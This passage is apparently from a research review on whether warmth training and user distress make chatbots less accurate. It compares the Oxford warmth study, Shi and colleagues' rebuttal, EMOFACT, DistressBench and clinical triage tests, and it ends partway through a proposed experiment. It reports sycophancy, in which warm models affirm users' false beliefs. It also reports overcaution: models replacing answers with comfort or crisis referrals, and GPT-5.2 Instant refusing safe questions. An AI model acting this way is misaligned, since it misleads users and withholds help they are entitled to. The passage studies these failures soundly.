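ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*W* + *β*₂*C* + *β*₃*WC* + adjustments for model and question set

Here *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, *W* is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original one, and *C* is 1 if the message contains the remark. The coefficient *β*₃ is a difference of differences. It shows how much more warmth raises the (logarithmic) odds of an error when the remark is there. The researchers converted the results back into percentage points:

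| Remark before the question | Extra errors of the warm models |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 points |
| Any of the three emotions | 8.87 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Anger | 7.9 points |
| Happiness | 6.9 points |
| Deference to the chatbot | 5.24 points |
| Low stakes | 7.3 points |

Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, so the higher figure for emotion in general comes almost entirely from sadness. Low-stakes remarks, such as "This is just out of curiosity", served as an unemotional control. They did not change the gap either, which means that adding a sentence is not enough on its own to widen it.

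The odds show the same pattern as the percentage points. Warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5 on plain questions and by 2 on sad ones.

The preprint gives results for each model. Averaged over all five, they fill in the kind of table that the first section of this report illustrated with invented numbers:

| | Plain questions | Sad remark first |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, wrong answers | 18.7% | 19.3% |
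| Warm models, wrong answers | 25.4% | 30.6% |
| Extra errors of the warm models | 6.8 points | 11.3 points |

The sad remarks lowered the original models' accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with about 5 points for the warm models. The small drop in the original models fits the tiny effects Zhao and colleagues found when they put an emotional sentence in front of an unchanged problem.

The average hides large differences between models, though:

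| Model | Gap on plain questions | Gap with a sad remark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 points | 13.0 points |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 points | 20.8 points |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 points | 9.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 points | 2.3 points |

Sadness widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in two, including GPT-4o, the only one of the five that served as a major commercial chatbot. The warm version of Mistral-Small got more questions right when the user was sad than when the question came alone. The overall effect is highly statistically significant, but the regression treats each of some 160,000 answers as a separate observation. Those answers came from only five pairs of models and five sad remarks, so it is much less certain that sadness would widen the gap in another model.

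### Adding a false belief

In another set of messages, the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This made every model less accurate, but it affected the warm models more. Across these messages, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the message also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

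These two figures understate what emotion adds, because the 11 points already include the emotional messages. The per-model results allow a cleaner comparison. These are simple averages over the five models:

| Remark | Gap without a belief | Gap with a false belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 points | 8.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Low stakes | 6.6 points | 8.4 points | 1.8 points |
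| Sadness | 11.3 points | 14.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Happiness | 6.3 points | 10.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Anger | 7.8 points | 11.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Closeness | 6.3 points | 11.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Deference | 4.7 points | 10.0 points | 5.3 points |

The last column is the best measure of sycophancy in the narrow sense, because it includes only the extra errors that appear once the user has stated a false belief. By that measure, sad, happy and angry messages made the warm models more sycophantic by about the same amount, and messages expressing closeness or deference had a larger effect. Warm models gave their worst answers to users who were both sad and mistaken, mainly because sadness lowered the models' accuracy even when the user expressed no belief.

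The warm models gave relatively good answers to users who looked up to the chatbot, as long as those users only asked a question. That advantage mostly disappeared when they also suggested a wrong answer. The averages have no confidence intervals, so a one-point difference between two rows means little, but the gap between 1.8 and 5.3 is more likely to be real.

### Where "30% less accurate" comes from

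The abstract of the *Nature* paper says warmth lowers accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The researchers don't explain the range, but it seems to describe the worse cases. The drop reaches 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model, remark and belief. Nearly all of those cases involve Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest drop was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B when a sad user stated a false belief. GPT-4o's drops were mostly between 2 and 8 points.

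The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reported percentage-point changes as percentages. It described the warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate" and as making 10% to 30% more mistakes. Neither figure follows from the data. On plain questions, the error rate rose from 18.7% to 25.4%, a 36% increase, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 74.6%, an 8% decrease. In Qwen-32B's worst case, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a 36% decrease.

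The paper's own relative figure is even higher, at 60% more errors on average. This figure is the average of the relative increases on the four question sets, and a set on which the original models made few errors, such as the disinformation questions, can show a large relative increase from a small absolute one. The widely repeated finding that warm models were "about 40%" more likely to affirm false beliefs is also relative. The original models got about a quarter of those questions wrong, so an increase of 11 percentage points is a relative increase of roughly 40%.

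### Ruling out other causes

Warmth raised errors by 6.99 points even after adjusting for reply length. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, which left less room for the right answer, but errors fell by only 0.32 points for every 100 extra characters.

Training could also have made the models less capable in general. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. Most scores stayed within 3 points of the original models' scores, but Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So most of the warm models still had the knowledge but answered worse in free conversation. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

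Refusals could also have distorted the comparison. The researchers left them out of the scores, except on the disinformation questions, where a refusal counted as correct. The original Llama models each declined more than 600 of 14,000 medical messages, while the warm versions declined about 50. The warm models may have attempted hard questions that the originals avoided. Even getting all of those wrong would add less than 5 points to their error rate on MedQA. The other three models showed no such drop in refusals.

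As the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be terse and unemotional. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. When the user was sad, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 0.6 points after cold training and 20.8 points after warmth training. This is good evidence that training on these conversations does not have to reduce accuracy.

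But cold training is not the same as training with no change of tone. GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so a language model had processed them twice. Cold training may also help a model. Llama-70B's accuracy on the plain questions rose by 7.1 percentage points after it. If ordinary training on these conversations lowered a model's accuracy by 7 points and learning to be direct raised it by 7, the cold model would look undamaged. Cold training of GPT-4o was also unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) than for the warm version, which could by itself have kept the cold model closer to the original.

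### The same kind of conversations with the tone left alone

Shi and colleagues built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same ShareGPT data and made three versions of it. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies. The second had warm replies that followed the Oxford instructions. The third, which they call adaptive, varied the tone with the request: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical and other high-stakes matters, and warm for personal troubles. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen3.

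Training on the original replies lowered accuracy at least as much as training on the warm ones. The DeepSeek model lost 27 points on GSM8K after training on the original replies and 23 after training on the warm ones. On TriviaQA, it lost 14 and 5 points respectively. The researchers attribute this to distribution shift, a difference between the training text and the tests. ShareGPT consists of long, rambling chats, while the tests consist of single, precise questions, so a model that adapts to the chats may get worse at answering the questions.

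They then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, again in a warm and an adaptive version. Three of their benchmarks, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, were also used in the Oxford study, so these results are the closest comparison. The first column below shows the average change on those benchmarks across the three models. The second shows the change in empathy on CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions on which GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5.

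| Training data | Accuracy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, original replies | −6.3 points | −0.50 |
| ShareGPT, warm replies | −5.9 points | +0.60 |
| ShareGPT, adaptive replies | −5.8 points | −0.38 |
| Task-matched, warm replies | −0.6 points | −0.05 |
| Task-matched, adaptive replies | −1.9 points | −0.04 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence against the Oxford conclusion. Warm rewriting made the models much more empathetic and, on these questions, did not reduce accuracy beyond the loss that the training caused anyway.

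The task-matched rows are less convincing. This training did far less harm, but by this measure it also made the models hardly any warmer, so it doesn't show that a model can become much warmer without harm. (The team's own empathy scorers did find small gains from the warm version in nearly every comparison.) The training also used fewer than a third as many examples, which gave the models less opportunity to change. Some of the examples came from the training sections of the same benchmarks, including MedQA, though not TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. The experiment had no version with an unaltered tone, the control that made the ShareGPT experiment informative.

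### Warmth by instruction

Both teams also tried using a system prompt to tell a model to be warm, with nearly the same instructions. Damage from training can't explain the results of these tests.

In the Oxford tests, instructing a chatbot to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. Averaged over the four question sets, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy rose 4.4 points on plain questions but fell 3.7 points when the user was sad and stated a false belief.

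Shi and colleagues tested eight prompts, including the Oxford prompt, on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. One, a minimal prompt, called for direct, accurate answers without emotional language. Another, "selective empathy", instructed the model to be concise on factual questions, to acknowledge feelings in a sentence or two when the topic was sensitive, and never to trade accuracy for warmth.

| | Minimal | Oxford warmth prompt | Selective empathy |
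|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | | | |
| GSM8K | 91.5% | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 82.0% | 80.9% | 83.3% |
| MedQA | 75.6% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.67 | 4.34 | 3.35 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| GSM8K | 39.0% | 64.6% | 35.6% |
| TriviaQA | 66.4% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 74.3% | 57.9% | 79.5% |
| MedQA | 55.0% | 42.6% | 61.8% |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.47 | 4.67 | 3.64 |

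Llama's losses of 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA are among the largest in either study, and they happened without any training. They give some support to the Oxford position, even though the team that reported them disputes it. They don't prove that warmth was responsible, because the minimal prompt told the model to focus on accuracy and the warmth prompt did not mention accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's loss on TriviaQA may be partly due to scoring. The researchers accepted only answers that matched the reference, so a chatty paraphrase could count as wrong.

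Llama's math score, by contrast, rose with the warmth prompt. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long prompt happened to help Llama organize its reasoning. Their starting score for Llama on GSM8K was 39%, and the math example they print requires the model to return only a number in a fixed format. Ibrahim and colleagues had measured the same model at 77% after asking it to reason step by step. If Shi and colleagues' explanation is right, their GSM8K scores depend heavily on whether the model works through a problem before answering, so changes in those scores are weak evidence about the effect of warmth.

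Selective empathy kept accuracy close to or above the minimal prompt's level, except for a small loss on GSM8K, partly because its answers showed little empathy. GPT-4o-mini scored lower on empathy than with the minimal prompt, apparently because it applied the instruction not to add "unnecessary warmth" too strictly, even in counselling. A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second did slightly better on empathy for both models, and raised TruthfulQA to 85.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 79.9% for Llama. But the questions in these benchmarks are mostly either factual or emotional, so they don't test the case selective empathy is meant for, in which a distressed user asks something with a right answer.

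The models sided with the user in 77% to 96% of cases, and no prompt reduced this much. This part of the test used philosophical, political and research questions on which the user had stated an opinion, so agreeing was not necessarily an error. It measures something different from the Oxford questions, where the user's belief was false.

### Does adaptive tone do better?

Training a model to vary its tone had mixed results. With ShareGPT data, the adaptive version lost as much accuracy on the three shared benchmarks as the constantly warm version and was less empathetic than the untrained models. With task-matched data, the adaptive version did slightly worse on those benchmarks than the warm one.

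Its advantage was in honesty under pressure. MASK, the source of the Oxford disinformation questions, tests whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true, for instance when a user demands an article proving that the moon landings were faked. After task-matched training, the scores changed as follows:

| Model | Always warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −23 points | −8 points |
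| Qwen3-8B | −9 points | +20 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −13 points | −6 points |

The adaptive version was also more honest than the warm one in all three models after ShareGPT training. This suggests that tone does matter when the right answer requires disagreeing with the user, which is where Ibrahim and colleagues expected warmth to do harm. However, adaptive training included examples of firm correction, and these may have taught the models to contradict people more than the reduction in warmth did. MASK scores are also erratic. Training Qwen3 on the original ShareGPT replies, with no attempt to make it more honest, doubled its score from 31% to 63%.

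In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for empathetic replies instead of giving it examples to copy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points and most other scores barely changed. This looks like the trade-off the Oxford study describes. But the experiment was a single run, with no second model trained on a different reward for comparison, so it is open to the same objection they raise against the Oxford study.

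### What would settle the dispute

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Shi and colleagues trained on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, as the Oxford team used for its open models, and at twice the learning rate. They tested only small models, and the one small model in the Oxford study was also the one that lost general knowledge. Their MedQA and TruthfulQA questions were multiple choice, a format in which most of the Oxford models lost little or no accuracy after warmth training. It is quite possible that heavy training on old chats damages small models whatever the tone of the chats, and that warmth causes separate errors that appear mainly in free conversation.

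The later study also does not challenge the finding about sadness. It tested some models on questions with emotional sentences added, but only untrained models and those with task-matched training, not those trained on ShareGPT. It cites the Oxford preprint without discussing its cold-training control. The Oxford team does not appear to have published a reply.

To settle the question, researchers could prepare four versions of the replies in one set of conversations: the originals, a paraphrase in the same tone, a warm rewrite and a cold one. The paraphrase is needed because a language model that rewrites a reply may change its content as well as its style. They would train the same large and small models on each version with identical settings, repeat each run several times, and ask free-text questions with and without sad remarks and false beliefs. Comparing the untrained model with the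 one trained on the original replies would show how much accuracy is lost through training itself, while comparing the models trained on the paraphrased and warm replies would show how much is lost through warmth.

If the paraphrase-trained models lost as much accuracy as the warm ones, on sad messages as well as plain ones, Shi and colleagues would be right that the cause is general damage from training. Their explanation already looks plausible for plain questions and small models. But the evidence from sad messages favors warmth as a cause in at least some models. Cold training on the same conversations left Qwen-32B almost unchanged, and it is hard to see why general damage would make only the warm version 21 points worse with a sad user. All of these models are old, and nobody has run either experiment on the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT uses today.

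Both existing studies manipulate only the model's style, and the four-version experiment would too. Neither study measured whether a model had classified the user as sad, or changed that classification to see what followed, so they can't show that a deployed chatbot's reading of a user's mood has caused an error. To test that, researchers could remove the direction for the user's sadness from the warm Qwen-32B, as in the test proposed earlier for steering, and check whether the lost accuracy comes back.

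## When calming the user takes the place of the answer

A missing answer lowers a chatbot's accuracy score as much as a wrong one, but the two affect the user differently. If the chatbot only tells the student with the broken loop to take a break, the student at least knows that the bug is still there. A confident but wrong correction may waste another hour of their time. De-escalation can lead to either failure, or to a milder one in which the chatbot gives the right answer but shortens it or puts it after several lines of comfort.

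### Missing, worse and buried answers

Researchers can separate missing answers from worse ones by splitting accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = *a* × *q*

Here *a* is the share of questions that the chatbot attempts, and *q* is its accuracy on those. In this invented example, the same chatbot gets calm and distressed versions of the same questions:

| | Attempted | Right when attempted | Right overall |
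|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 98% | 90% | 88.2% |
| Distressed | 88% | 89% | 78.3% |

Accuracy falls by 9.9 points, which divides as follows:

change = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) × *q*₁ + *a*₂ × (*q*₂ − *q*₁)

The first term is −10 × 0.90, or −9.0 points, from missing answers. The second is 0.88 × −1, or about −0.9 points, from worse answers. A developer who saw only the drop from 88.2% to 78.3% might try to improve the chatbot's reasoning, when the main fix is to stop it from skipping questions.

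The split can mislead if the chatbot skips the hardest questions, because *q* then rises even though none of its answers has improved. Comparing only the questions it attempted in both versions avoids this.

Neither factor shows whether the answer was buried, because a judge that finds the correct fix in the last line still gives it full marks. To measure the delay, researchers have to record where in the reply the answer begins. A judge can also easily miss that an answer was shortened. The reply to the student might give the right `range` but leave out the reason, so the student makes the same mistake in the next loop.

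### Feelings next to factual questions

Shi and colleagues, whose training experiments the previous section described, also built a test called EMOFACT. They took 1,664 questions from ten benchmarks, including math, code, trivia, medicine and requests for harmful content. Without changing the questions, they added a handwritten sentence that was sad, angry, happy or desperate, such as "Deadline in 30 minutes. I need this now." The sentence came either before or after the question, so each question had eight emotional versions, 13,312 in all.

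They tested two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They tested each model in its original form and after each of the two kinds of task-matched training, making six versions in all.

The largest loss was in medical reasoning, a set of 100 questions with free-text answers that GPT-4o marked. The original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and the researchers report that it sometimes pointed users to crisis support instead of answering. Its honesty score, from the MASK benchmark, rose by 11 points. Both changes depended on where the sentence was and which emotion it expressed:

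| Emotional sentence | Medical reasoning | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | −1 point | −1 point |
| After the question | −26 points | +24 points |
| Happy | −4 points | +7 points |
| Sad | −14 points | +17 points |
| Angry | −17 points | 0 points |
| Desperate | −18 points | +22 points |

When the emotional sentence comes last, Llama may reply to the feeling and ignore the request. That would explain most of the results in both columns more simply than Shi and colleagues' suggestion that emotion makes models more careful and more likely to put honest help ahead of agreement. A reply that only comforts the user is a wrong answer to a medical question, but if the request is for an article proving that the moon landings were faked, it may count as honest because it contains no false claims. Anger doesn't fit this explanation, because it lowered the medical score without raising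 the honesty score.

The researchers don't report how often Llama offered crisis support instead of an answer, so we can't tell how much of its accuracy loss came from missing answers and how much from worse ones. If missing answers explained the whole loss, Llama would still have been right on 43% of the questions it attempted, but it would have skipped about a third of all questions, and about 60% of those where the emotional sentence came last. Those shares seem high for something that happened "sometimes", so the answers it did give probably got worse too.

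On MedQA, where Llama only had to choose an option, its score rose by 4 points with the emotional sentences, so it had not simply lost its medical knowledge. Multiple-choice questions leave less room to respond to the user's feelings, which again suggests that the problem was partly the kind of reply Llama gave. However, the two sets contain different questions.

Some of the sentences may also have changed the medical question. One sad user writes that they "can't stop shaking", which a model could take for a symptom. EMOFACT has no unemotional sentences for comparison. The happy ones are a partial substitute, and Llama's score fell only 4 points with them, so adding a sentence is unlikely by itself to explain the larger losses.

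The other results are less dramatic:

- Medical reasoning fell in four of the other five versions, by 4 to 6 points, and rose by 3 in the last. With only 100 questions, differences this small could be chance.
- Honesty rose in all six versions, by 5 to 24 points, and always rose more when the emotional sentence came after the question.
- The models agreed slightly less often with users' stated opinions, usually by no more than 3 points.
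- Trivia scores fell by up to 5 points and never rose.
- Happy sentences did the least harm to accuracy, but they gave the lowest or joint lowest rate of safe replies to harmful requests in every version. In the original Llama, that rate fell by 6.5 points.

An emotional sentence sometimes lowers accuracy more at the start of a message than at the end. The original DeepSeek model lost 10 points on math when the emotional sentence came first and only 1 point when it came last.

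Llama's drop in medical accuracy may be mainly a problem of small models. When the researchers used the Oxford team's prompt to make Llama warm, its medical-reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. The same prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 61% to 63%. GPT-4.1-mini lost little accuracy when Li and colleagues added an anxious sentence to its diagnosis questions.

### Patients who are afraid

All three problems appear in a test of larger models on real cases. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery. When doctors find one in the brain that hasn't burst, they have to weigh the risk of a rupture against the risk of treatment. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) put 67 such cases to ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro through their public websites. The cases came from a hospital whose specialists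 had recommended treating 18 of the patients and monitoring the other 49.

The researchers gave each model every case in four forms. One was a clinician's description, and another was a neutral account in the patient's voice. The other two repeated the patient's account and added a statement that the patient was afraid, in one case of treatment and in the other of leaving the aneurysm untreated. The researchers ran each form five times and used the most common recommendation.

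Claude always committed to a recommendation when a clinician described the case. It failed to commit in 4 cases when a neutral patient asked, 7 when the patient feared going untreated, and 13 when the patient feared treatment. The researchers' figures for agreement with the specialists leave out the cases without a commitment. Putting those cases back gives a real example of the split between attempts and accuracy:

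| Claude's recommendations | Neutral patient | Patient afraid of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 63 of 67 (94.0%) | 54 of 67 (80.6%) |
| Matched the specialists when committed | 74.6% | 77.8% |
| Matched the specialists overall | 47 of 67 (70.1%) | 42 of 67 (62.7%) |

With fear, five fewer patients got the specialists' recommendation, because Claude more often recommended nothing definite. The middle row alone doesn't show this, and would suggest that fear made Claude's advice slightly better.

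In ten cases Claude went from recommending treatment to not committing, and it never did the reverse. This may not be a failure, because these decisions are often close and a patient's fear of surgery is a legitimate reason to discuss the options further. The study can't show whether Claude was taking the patient's preference into account or avoiding an upsetting answer. When patients feared treatment, the other two models each failed to commit in just one case.

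Fear also changed some of the advice, though between 78% and 97% of the recommendations stayed the same. ChatGPT recommended coiling, in which doctors reach the aneurysm through a blood vessel, in 21 cases with a neutral patient and in 28 with a patient afraid of going untreated. Across all the models and both fears, 18 recommendations moved away from the specialists' choice and 10 moved towards it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

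When patients feared going untreated, 85% of Gemini's replies opened with empathy and only 4.5% gave the recommendation in the first 50 characters. When patients feared treatment, the figures were 40% and 30%. Burying the recommendation was only a small drawback here because the replies were short, averaging 125 and 113 words respectively. The researchers did not analyze the wording of replies to neutral patients, so these figures only compare replies to two kinds of fear.

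Patients can notice when a chatbot tells them to see a doctor instead of answering their question. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of people using chatbots while seeking healthcare, one participant asked for advice on care at home, but the chatbot "kept telling me to see a doctor right away". The diary doesn't give the symptoms, so the advice may have been right.

### "Stop. Take a breath."

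The best-known example of unwanted calming comes from ChatGPT. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 3, 2026), OpenAI admitted that its previous everyday model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Hall reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* that these formulaic replies had become the subject of memes.

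In OpenAI's example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you," though the user had not said that they felt broken. GPT-5.3 Instant still reassures the user, but less directly. It begins with the difficulty of dating in the city, adds in the same sentence that there usually isn't anything wrong with the people who struggle, and later describes this as "not a personal failure".

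Both models then give a long list of possible reasons, so the unwanted comfort delayed the answer by a couple of sentences but did not replace it. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. In its example, a user asks for help with the flight of an arrow, and the old model first explains at length what it won't calculate because it is cautious about weapons, not because of the user's mood.

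The announcement is good evidence that the behavior existed and that users complained about it. It doesn't show that the behavior made answers less accurate. GPT-5.3 Instant made 9.6% to 26.8% fewer factual errors, depending on the test. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model uses web searches, and it doesn't attribute the improvement to the change in tone.

### What reduces frustration

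Solving a user's problem can also calm them. If the student is upset because the loop stops at 9, fixing the loop may calm them more than sympathy would.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested the effects of competence and warmth separately. They told a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal competence and warmth, in all nine combinations. Each of 58 people chatted with all nine versions about biology, history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships, then rated their frustration on a 7-point scale.

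| Change in the chatbot | Effect on frustration |
|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | −1.95 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | −2.16 |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | −0.67 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | −0.74 |

The chatbot's competence reduced frustration almost three times as much as its warmth did. Between the minimal and maximal settings, participants' ratings of its competence rose by 2.97 points and their ratings of its warmth by 2.83, so the difference isn't simply because the changes in competence were easier to notice.

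Most of the reduction in frustration came from making an incompetent chatbot moderately competent. Going from medium to maximal competence reduced frustration by only about 0.2 points, so a chatbot that already answers well may gain little from answering even better. The participants also weren't upset when they began, so the experiment measured how much the chatbot annoyed them rather than how well it calmed people already in distress.

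Software engineers give similar reasons for their frustration. Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025) surveyed 62 of them for *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* and found that the main cause was an incorrect or unhelpful answer, followed by the model misunderstanding what they wanted. The survey can't show how they would have reacted if the model had given a wrong answer more sympathetically, but few would probably prefer that to working code.

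A chatbot can be sympathetic and still solve the user's problem. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) compared two customer-service chatbots, one of which responded to customers' emotions. About two-thirds of participants reported that their problem was solved, whichever chatbot they used. Their negative feelings fell after both conversations, and the emotion-sensitive chatbot did not improve their mood significantly more than the other. Even so, they rated it as more capable, knowledgeable and trustworthy.

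In this experiment, emotional sensitivity did not measurably affect whether the chatbot solved the problem, but it made the chatbot seem more competent. A company that relied on customers' ratings could therefore mistake a more pleasant chatbot for a more effective one. The participants judged for themselves whether their problem was solved, which is less reliable than checking.

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people secretly played the part of a customer-service chatbot. Customers expressed gratitude after only 11.3% of the empathetic replies and joy after 3.6%, while some remained angry or annoyed. The researchers suggest that the customers' needs were still unresolved. Service staff tend to offer empathy when a conversation is already going badly, so these figures don't show that empathy fails to help.

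### When the answer should wait

In one EMOFACT example, a man's typing speed rises from 47 words per minute to 52 and then to 57, and the model has to give the average. The desperate version ends with the user "drowning in despair with no way to break free". The instructions allow only the number in the reply, so a model that answers "52" and nothing else gets full marks. A person who received the user's message would probably ask whether the user was all right, and a chatbot could reasonably do the same before or after giving the number.

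For some messages, it doesn't make sense to score the reply on accuracy. If a suicidal user asks for a fatal dose, a correct number is dangerous. If a frightened user describes a symptom but not how long it has lasted, the chatbot may do better to ask about that before answering. Evaluators have to decide whether the chatbot should have answered before they count a missing answer as a failure.

OpenAI's evaluation of distress responses from October 2025 measures this kind of judgment. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Automated tests then compared the update with the August version of GPT-5, using more than 1,000 conversations on each subject:

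| Subject | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Replies that met OpenAI's guidelines, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI also estimates that undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% in real use. This is substantial evidence that training can improve how a chatbot handles distress. The improvement looks smaller in the clinicians' ratings than in the automated tests, although the two used different older models for comparison. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The tests check whether replies follow OpenAI's own guidelines, so they don't show whether a user's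 distress affects the accuracy of homework help.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scores crisis replies in more detail. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and revised a checklist for each conversation, with every item weighted by importance. A model's score is the share of the total weight that its reply earns. The median score among the 25 models was 71.4%, and the highest was 88.4%.

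The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the harmful-content items and 85.2% of the compassion items, but only 46.0% of the de-escalation items. The highest de-escalation score was 74.6%. Many replies therefore expressed concern without doing much to calm the person, so empathic wording is a poor sign that a model has de-escalated.

The results also show why refusal is a bad measure of safety. One model returned no text in 34.2% of the conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have passed all of these empty replies. However, longer replies tended to score higher on the checklists, partly because they had room to cover more items, so the scores may favor replies in which a person in crisis has to search for the important part.

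A referral is sometimes the correct answer, and a chatbot can make too few referrals as well as too many. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on 60 medical scenarios, each in 16 variations. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the emergencies. It also sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026).

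The alerts that direct users to a suicide hotline also appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. The study didn't compare emotional with calm wording, so we can't tell from it whether emotion caused these errors. But its results show that simply increasing or reducing the number of referrals wouldn't fix the errors. For similar reasons, *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of mental-health tests, gives its lowest rating to replies that wrongly assume a crisis.

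Even with a perfect distress detector, a model would still have to respond well. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts about suicide and self-harm, with or without a label describing what the post expressed. They tested each version with and without a protocol that clinicians had helped write. They counted a referral as a failure to engage only if it replaced help.

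Adding the label is much like swapping a classifier's label, the test proposed in the first section, and it clearly changed the response strategy. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that lost the most on EMOFACT's medical questions, failed to engage with 12.9% of posts from a Reddit forum about suicide without the label and 1.2% with it. But the share of its replies with at least one risky feature rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

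Other models also gave worse replies once they had the label. On posts from X, the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant support services and advice to seek more urgent help than the situation required.

The clinicians' protocol worked much better. It gave instructions for acknowledging the disclosure, checking the person's immediate safety and connecting them to support. Without any label, it significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the protocol and the label, only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a risky feature.

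A small OpenAI model judged all of these replies, and it may have favored the kind of reply that the protocol described. The posts also contained no questions with known answers, so although the experiment shows that a label can change how a model responds to a user, it did not measure the label's effect on accuracy.

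## How to test a deployed chatbot

Goel and colleagues showed that telling a model about a user's state can change its reply, but they used posts with no right answers, so they couldn't measure accuracy. Most of the accuracy experiments used questions that could be scored but didn't control the model's response strategy. To find out whether a chatbot answers less accurately because it has read the user as upset, researchers would have to vary the emotion and the response strategy independently, check that the chatbot detected the emotion, and score the answers for accuracy.

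### Six versions of every question

The experiment starts with a large set of questions that have checkable answers, such as short programming problems like the student's broken loop. Each question has two matched versions, one with a distressed sentence and one with an unemotional sentence of the same length.

The chatbot then answers both versions under three instructions. In the "must calm" condition, it has to soothe the user while answering, and in the "must not calm" condition, it has to answer without soothing. In the "free choice" condition, it gets an irrelevant instruction of similar length, such as how to write dates, because a longer prompt can change answers by itself. None of the instructions should mention accuracy, because mentioning it in only one would give that condition an unfair advantage.

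These accuracy figures are invented:

| | Free choice | Must calm | Must not calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm message | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Distressed message | 84% | 82% | 89% |

With *A* for accuracy, the effects are:

total effect = *A*(distressed, free) − *A*(calm, free) = 84 − 90 = −6

effect of strategy, distressed messages = *A*(distressed, must calm) − *A*(distressed, must not) = 82 − 89 = −7

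effect of strategy, calm messages = *A*(calm, must calm) − *A*(calm, must not) = 88 − 90 = −2

interaction = −7 − (−2) = −5

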